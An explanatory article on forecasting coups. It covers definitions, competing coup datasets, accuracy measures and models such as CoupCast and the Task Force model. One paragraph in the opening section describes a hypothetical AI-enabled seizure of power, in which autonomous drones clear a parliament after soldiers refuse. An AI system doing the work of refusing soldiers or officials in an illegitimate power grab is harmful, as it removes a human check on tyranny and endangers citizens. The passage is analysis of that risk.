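# Forecasting Coups and Adding AI Adoption to the Models

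## What is a coup, and what does a coup forecast say?

A coup d'état is an attempt by soldiers, or by other people inside the state, to remove a country's leader illegally. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counts 491 attempts between 1950 and September 2023, about half of them successful. They took place in 97 countries, about half the countries in the world. A coup forecast estimates the probability of a coup in each country over the next year or month. To produce one, a forecaster combines the record of past coups with data on each country's politics, economy and armed forces, and looks for conditions that tended to come before a coup. The researcher Jay Ulfelder produced annual forecasts for 2012 to 2015, and academic teams and IMF economists have built their own models.

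### Coups and other ways of seizing power

The IMF team took its definition from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which introduced a widely used dataset. A coup attempt is an illegal and overt move by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting head of government or head of state. "Overt" means that somebody visibly moved to take power, so plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. The target has to be the country's leader, so Nepalese police who rebelled against their officers over poor food rations staged a mutiny, not a coup. The attackers have to belong to the state, which excludes guerrilla armies, crowds of protesters and foreign invaders such as the Tanzanian troops who drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. Civilian politicians can qualify, as Mamadou Dia did when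 he led a coup attempt in Senegal in 1962 while he was prime minister. The definition does not require any deaths, and most attempts are bloodless.

In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, the coup scholars Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell describe a typical case. On 7 December 2025, armed men in military dress appeared on Benin's state television and announced that they had suspended the constitution and taken control. A day later, the government was fully back in charge.

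Benin's attempt counts as a failure because Powell and Thyne call a coup successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union in 1991 kept him out for three days, so their coup failed too. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but it is easier to check than the main alternative, which is whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing. To apply that test, a researcher would have to know what the plotters wanted.

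Powell and Thyne also dropped 52 events from their candidate list because the person seizing power was the leader already in office. These were self-coups (also called autogolpes or autocoups), in which a sitting leader takes or extends power by unconstitutional means. President Kais Saied of Tunisia did this in July 2021 when he dismissed his prime minister and suspended the elected parliament. Executive aggrandizement is the gradual weakening of the checks on an elected leader, and it often looks legal at each step. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, then wrote a new constitution and pushed many senior judges into early retirement. Some researchers forecast a broader category, irregular leadership change, which covers any removal or installation of a leader outside a state's rules. It includes coups, revolts and assassinations,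 and would include the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 2021.

An AI-enabled seizure of power is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group in which AI does work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. Examples have to be hypothetical, such as a president who sends autonomous drones to clear the parliament building after his soldiers refuse. Coups have needed many people's cooperation, and Dia's attempt in Senegal failed because he could not win support throughout the military. If AI can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, it might reduce that need, and fewer people could then stop a seizure of power by refusing to take part.

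### Reading a forecast

A coup forecast gives the probability of a coup in one country over one period, and that probability is usually low. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) gives estimates for 161 countries, based on separate models of successful and failed attempts that were then combined. Turkey, where a coup had failed six months earlier, had an estimated 4 percent chance of a successful coup and a 6 percent chance of a failed one, or 10 percent for an attempt of either kind. Burundi, which had been in crisis since its president sought a third term in 2015, ranked first at 12 percent.

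So even the country at the top of the list was far more likely to get through the year without a coup attempt than to have one. Adding up the countries' probabilities gives the average number of attempts the forecast implies. Ten countries at 10 percent each imply one attempt on average (10 × 0.10 = 1). If the ten risks are independent, the chance of no attempts is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent.

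Ward and Beger's probabilities for 2017 added up to about five coup attempts across all 161 countries. They thought this was probably too many, because their models were fitted largely to data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, whereas the average since 2001 had been two to four. They trusted the ranking of countries more than the probabilities themselves.

Whether 12 percent is high depends on the base rate, which is the share of country-years in which a coup attempt occurs. A country-year is one country observed for one year, and it is the usual unit in coup data. *Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker 2026), an IMF working paper on the economic damage that coups do, uses data on 213 countries from 1970 to 2023, or about 11,500 possible country-years. It records 308 coups in 251 country-years, because some countries had more than one coup in the same year. The base rate is therefore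 roughly 2 percent. The rate for a single month would be about a twelfth of that, or 0.2 percent, so monthly forecasts can look negligible even for countries in serious trouble.

Burundi's 12 percent was about six times the historical average. The United States got about 2 percent and ranked 103rd. Ward and Beger attributed this surprisingly high figure to infant mortality, which is one of the variables in their models and is higher in the United States than in other rich countries. They also warned that the models could not measure what was going on inside the White House or the Kremlin.

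Burundi had no coup attempt in 2017. In November of that year, Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe. Neither outcome shows whether the forecast was good, because an estimate of 12 percent is compatible with either a coup or no coup. The quality of forecasts can only be judged by comparing a large number of them with what happened.

### How researchers measure accuracy

The comparison has to be an out-of-sample test, meaning that it uses cases that played no part in fitting the model. Otherwise, a flexible model can fit the quirks of its own data so closely that it appears to predict the past perfectly, then fails on the next year. Ward and Beger gave their models data up to 2014 and forecast 2015, then moved forward a year and did the same again. In this test, Turkey's risk jumped in 2016, the year of its failed coup. It ranked 11th for a failed attempt and 26th for an attempt of any kind.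 This was a useful signal, though hardly a prediction that Turkey was about to have a coup.

Forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how well the probabilities match the frequency of coup attempts. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the country-years it gives a 10 percent chance should see an attempt. Ward and Beger's worry about their total of five concerned calibration.

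The other property is how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones. The percentage of correct answers is useless for measuring this, because with a base rate of 2 percent, someone who always predicts "no coup" will be right 98 percent of the time without ever warning of a coup. Researchers therefore use measures that focus on the rare cases. The table shows an invented model applied to 1,000 country-years, 20 of which had a coup attempt. The user sorts the country-years from highest to lowest predicted risk and decides how far down the list to raise an alarm.

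| Country-years flagged | Attempts caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Top 100 | 12 | 88 | 12% | 60% | 9% |
| Top 300 | 18 | 282 | 6% | 90% | 29% |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that had a coup attempt, and recall is the share of coup attempts that the user flagged. Going further down the list catches more coups but raises more false alarms, so the right place to stop depends on how disruptive it is to respond to an alarm. An embassy that only has to update its evacuation plan can accept a precision of 6 percent, but a government thinking of cutting off aid needs higher precision. Ward and Beger were making a claim about recall when they wrote that there was a good chance that any attempts in 2017 would fall among their 30 riskiest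 countries.

Two further measures summarise the whole list without requiring a cut-off. The AUC-ROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen coup case above a randomly chosen case without a coup, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC-ROC of about 0.86.

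The AUC-PR summarises precision across all levels of recall. A common way to calculate it is to weight the precision at each step by the recall that the step adds. For the table this is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 0.35 + 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 0.12. Guessing scores the base rate, here 0.02. The same list therefore has an AUC-ROC of 0.86 and an AUC-PR of 0.12, and both are correct. The gap comes from the 980 country-years without a coup. A false-alarm rate of 9 percent produces 88 false alarms among them, compared with 12 correctly flagged coups. For rare events such as coups, an AUC-ROC quoted alone makes a model look better than it is, so readers also need the precision or the AUC-PR.

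Neither area measures calibration. If a forecaster halved every probability, the countries would stay in the same order and both areas would be unchanged, but the expected number of coups would fall by half.

### How often coups happen

Calibration is hard partly because the base rate has changed a lot. Cebotari and colleagues found an average of 12 attempts a year in the 1960s, with a peak of 18 in 1966. Coups were then common in Latin America, and many newly independent African states were going through political turmoil. By 2010–19 the average had fallen to about 3 a year, the lowest of any decade in the data. The Hindu, using Powell and Thyne's data, put the decade's total at 22, or about 2 a year.

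Then the number rose. Cebotari and colleagues count 15 attempts from 2020 to early September 2023, all but one of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The Hindu counts seven in 2021 alone. Another cluster came in late 2025, when soldiers took power in Madagascar in October and in Guinea-Bissau in November, and the attempt in Benin followed in December.

The latest addition is Niger, where soldiers fought forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani for several hours in the capital, Niamey, on 29 August 2026. Tchiani had himself come to power in a coup in 2023. Some of the rebels were frontline troops from the south-west, where jihadist groups have inflicted heavy losses, according to Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026). ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) called it a mutiny, while Powell and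 Thyne tentatively entered it in their data as a coup attempt.

Adding these four cases to the earlier figures gives about 495 attempts since 1950 and about 19 since the start of 2020. The recent rate is a little under three a year, a quarter of the rate in the 1960s. It is higher than the 2010s rate based on The Hindu's total, but about the same based on the IMF's average. The change in outcomes is clearer. Ben Hammou and Powell, in their allAfrica article, counted 11 successful and 5 failed coups in Africa between 2020 and December 2025, a success rate of more than two thirds, compared with a long-run worldwide average of about half.

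The total of 495 is provisional. When Powell and Thyne added Niger, they warned that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to substantial revisions. Definitions affect the total even more than revisions do. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies.

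## How are coups counted?

A coup model learns from a list in which someone has marked whether each country had a coup attempt in each year. Several lists exist, and they differ by hundreds of events. Switching lists changes both the base rate and the cases from which the model learns to recognize a risky country.

### The main lists

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and combined the duplicates, then checked the remaining 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and news archives. For 377 of these, two or more of the earlier datasets agreed on the date and outcome. Powell and Thyne could confirm only 73 of the other 882. Adding seven new cases from the press brought the first version of their dataset to 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They rejected nearly two thirds of the candidates, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened,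 167 in which nobody had openly tried to take power, and 153 that were insurgencies. Their codebook gives a reason for each rejection, so other researchers can challenge individual decisions.

In January 2025, Cline Center staff reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had rejected and added 66 of them to their own list. The Cline Center uses a wider definition than Powell and Thyne. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, compare a dozen definitions, and the Cline project's covers sudden, irregular efforts to displace the leaders of any branch of government, not only the executive. Perpetrators can include rebels, and every event needs at least two sources. The Cline Center divides its 1,161 events into 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. "Attempted" here means failed, so the number of coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's sense is 472 plus 408, or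 880.

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, a newer dataset that records who led each coup and what they wanted. Colpus separates coups that only replace the leader from coups that change the regime. The first version covered coups up to 2019, and Chin later extended it. The regional totals for 1946 to 2022 in *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) add up to 593 attempts, including 222 in Africa and 194 in the Americas.

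The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research centre, keeps a list of coups based mainly on Keesing's, a long-running digest of world news. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) sort events into successful coups, failed coups, plots and alleged plots. They cover only countries with more than 500,000 people, which excludes the 1977 coup in Seychelles that Powell and Thyne count. The center's *Data Page* now offers the list up to 2021.

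Two other datasets track leaders instead of coups. Archigos, by Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, records how each leader entered and left office, and whether the change followed the country's rules. REIGN, which Curtis Bell developed at the One Earth Future Foundation, follows leaders month by month and adds elections and regime types. Records of entries and exits are useful for studying irregular leadership change, but they omit failed coups, about half of all attempts, because the leader stays in office. REIGN fills this gap with coup data from Powell and Thyne, so it cannot serve as an independent check on their count.

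| Dataset | Years | One entry is | Plots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950 to 2026 | a coup attempt | left out | about 495 |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | a coup event | included, with a label | 1,161 (880 without conspiracies) |
| Colpus | 1946 to 2022 | a coup attempt | left out | 593 |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1946 to 2021 | a coup event | included, in two categories | no headline total |
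| Archigos | 1875 to 2015 | a leader | – | counts leaders |
| REIGN | 1950 to 2021 | a leader in one month | – | counts leaders |

### Why the totals differ

The lists disagree even about successful coups, which are hard to hide. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, less confident about failed ones, and least confident about plots. Yet the Cline Center has 472 realised coups, while *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular transfers of power, takes only 245 successful ones from Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2024. The Cline list covers a few more years at either end, but they cannot account for a gap of more than 200. Most of the gap must come from differences in what each team counts as a coup.

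Coup datasets differ partly in who can carry out a coup and against whom. A rebel army that captures the capital can enter the Cline list but not Powell and Thyne's. The Cline Center codes the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup. Powell and colleagues point out that the attack does not fit the usual academic definitions, because these require a target who holds power and the rioters were trying to keep the sitting president in office. They add that Marshall and Marshall regard Donald Trump's actions after the election as an auto-coup, a category that the pair record separately and do not count as coups.

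Plots account for almost a quarter of the Cline Center's list, but distinguishing a plot from an attempt takes judgement. Colpus leaves out the plots that Sudan's transitional authorities said they had foiled in July 2019 and October 2020. It includes another they announced in September 2021 because, Chin and Kirkpatrick explain, observers generally accept that the plotters "actually moved" that time. The Cline Center first recorded events in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup, then reclassified them as a conspiracy in its 2024 release.

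Datasets differ in how long plotters must hold power for a coup to count as successful. Powell and Thyne require seven days, and Marshall and Marshall require at least a month. A longer threshold reclassifies some successes as failures but doesn't change the number of attempts, so it affects models of successful coups but hardly affects models of attempts.

Doubtful reports are harder to compare because each team works from different sources. Powell and Thyne discarded events they could not find evidence for, although they acknowledged that earlier authors might have had sources in other languages or first-hand knowledge. The Cline Center's two-source rule is also strict in principle, but its staff have kept finding events that meet it. Between late 2020 and February 2026, they added 222 events and removed two. At least 113 of the additions came from rereading Colpus and Powell and Thyne's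 rejects, not from new coups.

Loose wording adds to the confusion. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, use Powell and Thyne's data to report 112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups in Africa since 1950. The 112 are almost certainly only the failed attempts, since otherwise all but one attempt would have succeeded. That makes 223 attempts in total up to 2025, very close to the 222 in Colpus up to 2022. The two lists differ much more in the Americas, where Colpus has 194 attempts and Powell and Thyne had 145 up to 2010. Coups have been rare there since 2010, so the difference probably comes from coding decisions and from the late 1940s, which only Colpus covers.

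### Disputed cases

Two careful teams classified Senegal's crisis of December 1962 differently. Powell and Thyne record a failed coup by the prime minister, Mamadou Dia. Marshall and Marshall list it among cases of rulers subverting the constitution, and they name Dia's opponent, President Léopold Senghor, as the one responsible. They do not count such self-coups as coups. Whether a model's training data includes a coup attempt in Senegal in 1962 therefore depends on which list is used.

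Whether Togo had a coup in 2005 depends on whether there was anyone to overthrow. President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died on 5 February, and the army installed his son, Faure Gnassingbé, although the constitution gave the interim presidency to the speaker of parliament. Chin, Hibbert and Rector (2025), in *Voting for Togo's Personalist Dictatorship*, call this a "veto coup" because it blocked the lawful successor. Chin co-created Colpus, so this is good evidence of how that team sees the case. Marshall and Marshall's rules suggest it was not a coup, because they exclude transfers of office that follow a ruler's death. Faure Gnassingbé would also fail their one-month test, since he stepped down after about three weeks, before winning an election in April, according to Infoplease's *Faure Gnassingbé, 2005 News*. Three weeks is long enough for Powell and Thyne, so under their definition the answer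 depends on whether the speaker became the "sitting executive" when Eyadéma died. The case is simpler to classify in Archigos, because one leader died in office and another entered outside the rules.

Powell and Thyne would presumably count Togo as a coup, because they seem to have counted Chad. When President Idriss Déby died in battle in April 2021, Chad's army installed his son and passed over the head of the national assembly, much as in Togo. Chin and Kirkpatrick include this among seven successful African coups between 2020 and 2022. Later coups in Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau bring the total to eleven. Yekple and Mitkov take the same total from Powell and Thyne for 2020 to 2025, and the two match only if Powell and Thyne counted Chad.

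The same sum implies that they counted the October 2025 takeover in Madagascar. That case is arguable because the takeover had some legal cover. Soldiers joined street protests against President Andry Rajoelina, who fled the country. Parliament voted to impeach him, and the constitutional court invited the soldiers' commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, to act as head of state. Someone who gives weight to the vote and the court could describe this as a popular uprising with a constitutional ending, but people who focus on the soldiers' armed power will call it a coup.

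Marshall and Marshall's list for the Center for Systemic Peace stops in 2021, but it covers an earlier crisis in Madagascar. In March 2009 President Marc Ravalomanana resigned after Rajoelina led weeks of protests and army units mutinied, refusing to confront the crowds. Powell and Thyne count this as a coup, while Marshall and Marshall classify it as a resignation forced by a loss of authority. They differ in the same way over Honduras, where soldiers removed the president in June 2009. Marshall and Marshall don't count a coup there, on the grounds that Congress then followed constitutional procedure in appointing a replacement. Madagascar's 2025 case fits their definition of a coup better than the events of 2009 did, because an officer took the presidency for himself, but their past decisions don't settle how they would classify it.

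### Secret plots, invented plots and uneven reporting

Definitions can at least be written down and compared. It is harder to correct for events that never became public, or that never happened.

Governments that break up a plot often have good reason to keep it quiet, since publicity would show that the army is divided. Even open attempts can leave little evidence. In March 2021 an air force unit attacked Niger's presidential palace, and half an hour of heavy gunfire followed. Chin and Kirkpatrick knew of no public trial, and the army quietly dismissed six officers more than a year later. A plot that ended with arrests in a barracks would leave much less.

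Secret plots that are foiled don't appear in the coup record, so a model treats the years in which they happened as quiet. Suppose one ruler is popular with the army, while another is hated but has informers in every unit. Neither country has a recorded attempt, so the model rates both as safe. This may be a correct forecast of attempts as long as the informers do their job. If they stop, the second country becomes dangerous, with no warning in the coup record. Secret plots also distort tests of accuracy, because a forecaster who rightly flagged the second country is marked as having raised a false alarm.

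Plots that governments invent as a pretext for repression cause the opposite error, and records of them can contain little detail. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* lists an alleged plot in Guinea in November 2003 with an "unspecified" leader and no deaths. If a researcher counts such allegations as coups, crackdowns on the opposition may predict them very well. The model would then be forecasting government announcements, and it would look more accurate than it is. Leaving out all plots avoids this problem but also excludes the real ones. The lists that label plots separately let a researcher fit the model with and without them and see whether the predictors change.

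Even genuine, overt attempts can go uncounted if the press doesn't report them. About 77 percent of the sources in Powell and Thyne's original dataset were New York Times articles. If two groups of countries each have 1,000 country-years and 40 real attempts, but the press reports all 40 in the first group and only 24 in the second, a model will estimate annual risks of 4 percent and 2.4 percent. The first group will seem two thirds riskier, and anything that sets it apart, such as a freer press or closer ties to the United States, may look like a cause of coups.

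Powell and Thyne tested for this bias by checking whether the alleged coups for which they had found no evidence were concentrated in particular regions or years. The share of alleged coups without evidence was highest in regions that Western media cover least, but the differences were not statistically significant. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the test included only events that at least one earlier researcher had heard about and so could not include attempts that nobody reported.

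Revisions to coup lists make forecasts harder to test. The Cline Center's list now includes old coups that were missing in 2020, so a model trained today on data up to 2015 may learn from events that a forecaster in 2015 could not have found in the list. Revisions can also introduce errors. On 10 February 2026 the Cline Center released a version that wrongly marked the successful coup in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025 as a conspiracy, and it replaced the file a week later. Anyone who downloaded the first file and filtered out conspiracies would have lost that coup. Powell and Thyne keep an archive of earlier versions of their list, so researchers can repeat a test with the data that existed at the time.

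Coups can also appear in the data used to predict them. Powell and Thyne found 38 events they considered coups in a leading armed conflict dataset from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In those cases, a model that uses armed conflict in the same year to predict coups would be using the coup to predict itself.

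## How do coup forecasting models work, and how accurate are they?

Researchers turn a list of past coups into a forecast by building a table with one row for each country-year and one column for each predictor, fitting a statistical model to it, and applying the model to the latest data. The teams with public test results used quite different procedures but reached similar accuracy. Roughly four out of five of the events they try to forecast happen in the fifth of countries they rank as riskiest, but nearly all the countries in that fifth have none in a given year.

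### The steps

Ward and Beger explained their 2017 forecasts in *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, a post on their blog, Predictive Heuristics. They modelled successful coups and failed attempts separately, because they wanted to say which was more likely in each country, and then calculated the chance of at least one of the two. For Turkey, with risks of 4 and 6 percent, this is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94), or about 10 percent. A model fitted directly to attempts of either kind was more accurate, but they didn't use it because its probabilities would not have been consistent with those from the other two models.

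Ward and Beger next matched the predictors to the coup data, lagging most predictors by one year, so that the row for 2017 holds values from 2016. A forecaster in January 2017 does not yet know that year's economic growth, and same-year figures can also reflect the coup itself. Election dates can also leak information about the future, though less visibly. Ghana's army overthrew the government in 1966, and elections followed in 1969. A column for "years until the next election" would show four in 1965, when nobody could have known about the 1969 election because the coup led to it. Partly for this reason, they left elections out.

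Combining several sources also loses data, because rows with missing values usually have to be dropped. Ward and Beger lost about 30 percent of country-years and a similar share of coup attempts, mostly because the World Bank had no figure for income per person. Many of the lost rows were for newly independent former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were common. They also dropped countries that later broke up, such as Ethiopia, because the World Bank's older figures cover only the territory that remains. This left 306 coup attempts to learn from, and forecasts for 161 of the world's 195 states.

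They then fitted their models to the years up to 2006 and tested them on 2007 to 2016. Political scientists often skip this kind of out-of-sample test. For *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, Cranmer and Desmarais (2016) searched political science journal articles published since 2005 and found 3,151 that mentioned logistic regression but only 283 that mentioned cross-validation or out-of-sample tests.

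The last step is to apply the model to the latest data and publish the forecasts. For 2017, some of these data did not exist yet, so Ward and Beger assumed that each country's regime type had not changed from a year earlier. The published forecasts therefore used slightly worse information than the test forecasts.

### Regressions, forests and averages

The simplest common model is logistic regression. It adds up the predictors, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a probability:

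p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of a coup attempt, the x's are the predictors and the b's are their coefficients. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the record of coup attempts and years without them as likely as possible. Adding 1 to a predictor multiplies the odds of an attempt by e^b. If b is 0.7, the odds roughly double, which raises a probability of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or one of 50 percent to about 67 percent.

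Because coups are rare, the coefficients in these models are unreliable. The estimates depend mainly on the few observations with a coup, so adding a thousand coup-free years from Norway and Switzerland contributes almost nothing. A model with ten predictors and 40 coups has four coups per coefficient, and one unusual case can shift the result. If every coup in the data happened in countries with a particular feature, the coefficient for that feature has no finite best value.

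Penalised regression uses the same formula but penalises large coefficients. The version that Ward and Beger used, the lasso, maximises the fit minus λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|). A higher λ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects predictors. The researcher usually sets λ by cross-validation, splitting the data into perhaps ten parts and predicting each from the others. When events are rare, each part contains only a few, and the selection can change from run to run. Baillie, Howe and colleagues had this problem in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021), which used data containing 109 outbreaks of instability. The lasso kept 11 predictors on average, and each run produced a different set.

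A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts country-years with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether infant mortality is above a certain level and whether the leader took power by force. A tree's estimate for a new country-year is the share of coup years in the group it falls into. The algorithm builds hundreds of trees on random resamples of the data, considers only a few randomly chosen predictors at each split, and averages the trees' estimates. The forest can detect thresholds and combinations of predictors that nobody specified in advance. But at a base rate of 1.2 percent, a group of 50 country-years contains an average of 0.6 coups, so a single coup can move a tree's estimate from zero to 2 percent. Some researchers balance the sample by discarding most of the country-years without coups. This inflates the estimated risks, so they have to convert the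 estimates back before interpreting them as probabilities.

Many forecasters average several models, which helps when the models make different mistakes, because those errors partly cancel out. Ward and Beger averaged a lasso and a random forest and found little difference from using either alone. They weighted the two models equally instead of favoring the better one, because estimating weights would have used up some of the few coups in their data and taken longer.

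### The Political Instability Task Force

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known model from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the United States Central Intelligence Agency. The model forecasts instability in general, two years ahead. It covers civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly sharp moves away from democracy. A coup against an elected government counts if it causes such a move, but a coup in which one general replaces another may not. Senegal's disputed crisis of December 1962 is listed as an adverse regime change, a classification that does not depend on whether the prime minister or the president was responsible.

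The model by Goldstone and colleagues has only four predictors: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. They chose these using the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that were stable around the same time, and compared conditions two years before the outbreak. The model correctly classified about 82 percent of each group.

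A quarter of the cases in these matched samples are outbreaks, compared with about 2 percent of country-years in the real world, which raises the share of outbreaks among high-scoring cases. In the samples, 87 percent of the highest-scoring tenth had an outbreak two years later. When the team forecast all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004, the highest-scoring tenth contained 14 outbreaks in roughly 125 country-years, or 11 percent.

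That second exercise is the better guide to accuracy. For each year, the team refitted the model to earlier data and ranked every country that was not already unstable. The top fifth of the ranking included 18 of the 21 outbreaks, a recall of 86 percent, but also 233 false alarms, so precision was only 7 percent (18 of 251). Burundi had been in an unstable period since 1988, so the test made no forecast for its coup of July 1996.

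The test was also slightly easier than a real forecast. Goldstone and colleagues refitted the coefficients with earlier data only, but they had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003, which covers most of the test period. Four outbreaks came to light after they had built the model, and three of those were in the top fifth, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later found that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade of that test and was relatively poor afterwards. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. Choosing the predictors with data from the test period may also have made the model look more accurate in that decade.

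Nobody can run the original model today, because its data on discrimination stopped in 2009, according to Baillie and colleagues. Neural networks predicted instability barely better than that model, a regression with four predictors, although Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need many variables and complicated interactions.

### Jay Ulfelder's forecasts

Ulfelder, who had been the task force's research director and one of Goldstone's co-authors, published annual coup forecasts on his blog. The forecasts became known when two countries in his top ten for 2012, Mali and Guinea-Bissau, had coups that spring, according to the blog post *Madagascar in the Top 5!... in 2013 Coup Risk Estimates* (2013).

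For 2014 he ranked countries by an unweighted average of two models and mapped the ranking in fifths, according to Mic's *This Map Shows Where The Next Military Coup Will Likely Happen*. His tests on past data suggested that the top fifth would contain nearly 80 percent of the countries with an attempt. The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014) quotes his example that if four countries had attempts that year, three would probably be in the top fifth and the fourth in the next. Thailand, where the army seized power that May, was tenth on the list, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014).

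When a journalist shaded an earlier map in finer gradations, Ulfelder objected that such models "aren't precise enough to sort countries that finely". The same caution applies to the probabilities. Ulfelder gave the United States a 0.15 percent chance of a coup attempt in 2014. Ward and Beger gave it about 2 percent for 2017, which is 13 times as high, although both models put the country well outside the risky group. Models that rank countries in roughly the same order can give very different probabilities, especially near zero, where there are almost no coups to calibrate against.

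### CoupCast

Every month, CoupCast estimated the probability that a coup would overthrow each national leader. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime change. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, an article based on reporting by The Washington Post, the inputs included economic output, infant mortality, election schedules, the age of the regime, and the leader's age and military background. Monthly data allow a forecast to respond to an approaching election or a new leader, but they also make coups a smaller share of the observations, and the team had only about 600 coups to learn from.

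The team used a random forest and a series of regressions. For the regressions, they fitted a model to data from 1950–74 and predicted 1975, then added the 1975 predictions to the dataset and refitted the model to predict 1976, and so on to the present. The models worked with the logarithm of the probability. On that scale, going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is as large a step as going from 5 to 10 percent, which preserves differences among low-risk countries. The team then combined the two sets of estimates with a generalized additive model, a regression that allows each input to have a curved effect. The two kinds of model were about equally good, and the combination was much better than either.

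It is hard to judge how good CoupCast's forecasts were because the article gives no accuracy scores. It reports that CoupCast "predicted" upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, but not how high the estimates were or how many other countries had similar ones. Another apparent success came in May 2022, when *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* (Reyna and Ben Hammou, 2022) noted that CoupCast had estimated a significant coup risk in Mali for the month in which its government announced a foiled coup. Observers doubted that the plot was real, so it is unclear whether the forecast was right.

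A letter to the Financial Times, republished by the International Republican Institute, gives CoupCast's collective risk for the whole world as 93 percent in 2019 and 83 percent in 2020. If this means the chance of at least one coup, and the countries' risks are independent, 83 percent corresponds to an average of 1.8 coups a year. The letter's writers agreed with a columnist that coups were not making a comeback. The Hindu counted seven coup attempts in 2021. With an average of 1.8, seven or more would occur in about one year in 400. CoupCast may have revised its estimates for 2021, but the letter's long-run argument, that coups had declined in every decade since 1950, gave no reason to expect this increase. One coup may also encourage another, which would make years with many coups more common than the independence assumption implies.

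Curtis Bell created CoupCast at One Earth Future, which managed it from 2016. Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank took over when Bell moved to maritime security, and in December 2021 the project went to the University of Central Florida. Jonathan Powell, co-author of the coup list, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. The estimates in the original public files end in August 2021. CoupCast's page announced a relaunch for spring 2025. The announcement was still there in January 2026, and there is no public sign that the relaunch took place.

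### Ward and Beger's forecasts and their test results

Before forecasting coups, Ward and Beger worked on the wider problem of irregular leadership change, which they began forecasting for the task force in 2014 (Ward and Beger 2017, *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*). Their coup forecasts for 2017 followed Ulfelder's example. For 2020 they dropped the lasso and used only random forests, fitted to data from 1960 to 2018. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* gives the results of test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, which the table shows below the results for the 2017 method.

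| Forecasts | Test years | Outcome | Base rate | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 2007–16 | Any attempt | – | 0.806 | 0.052 |
| 2017 method | 2007–16 | Successful coup | – | 0.732 | 0.038 |
| 2017 method | 2007–16 | Failed attempt | – | 0.836 | 0.030 |
| 2020 method | 2010–19 | Any attempt | 1.2% | 0.810 | 0.047 |
| 2020 method | 2010–19 | Successful coup | 0.7% | 0.781 | 0.043 |
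| 2020 method | 2010–19 | Failed attempt | 0.6% | 0.800 | 0.021 |

For forecasts of any coup attempt in 2010–19, the same ranking of cases produces an AUC-ROC of 0.810, which looks strong, and an AUC-PR of 0.047, which looks very low. On average, 19 percent of the cases without a coup rank above a coup case. In a year when 158 countries have no coup, about 30 of them would rank above the average coup country, so flagging every country down to that point would give a precision of only about 3 percent. Some coups rank much higher, which helps lift the AUC-PR to 0.047, about four times the 0.012 that guessing would score.

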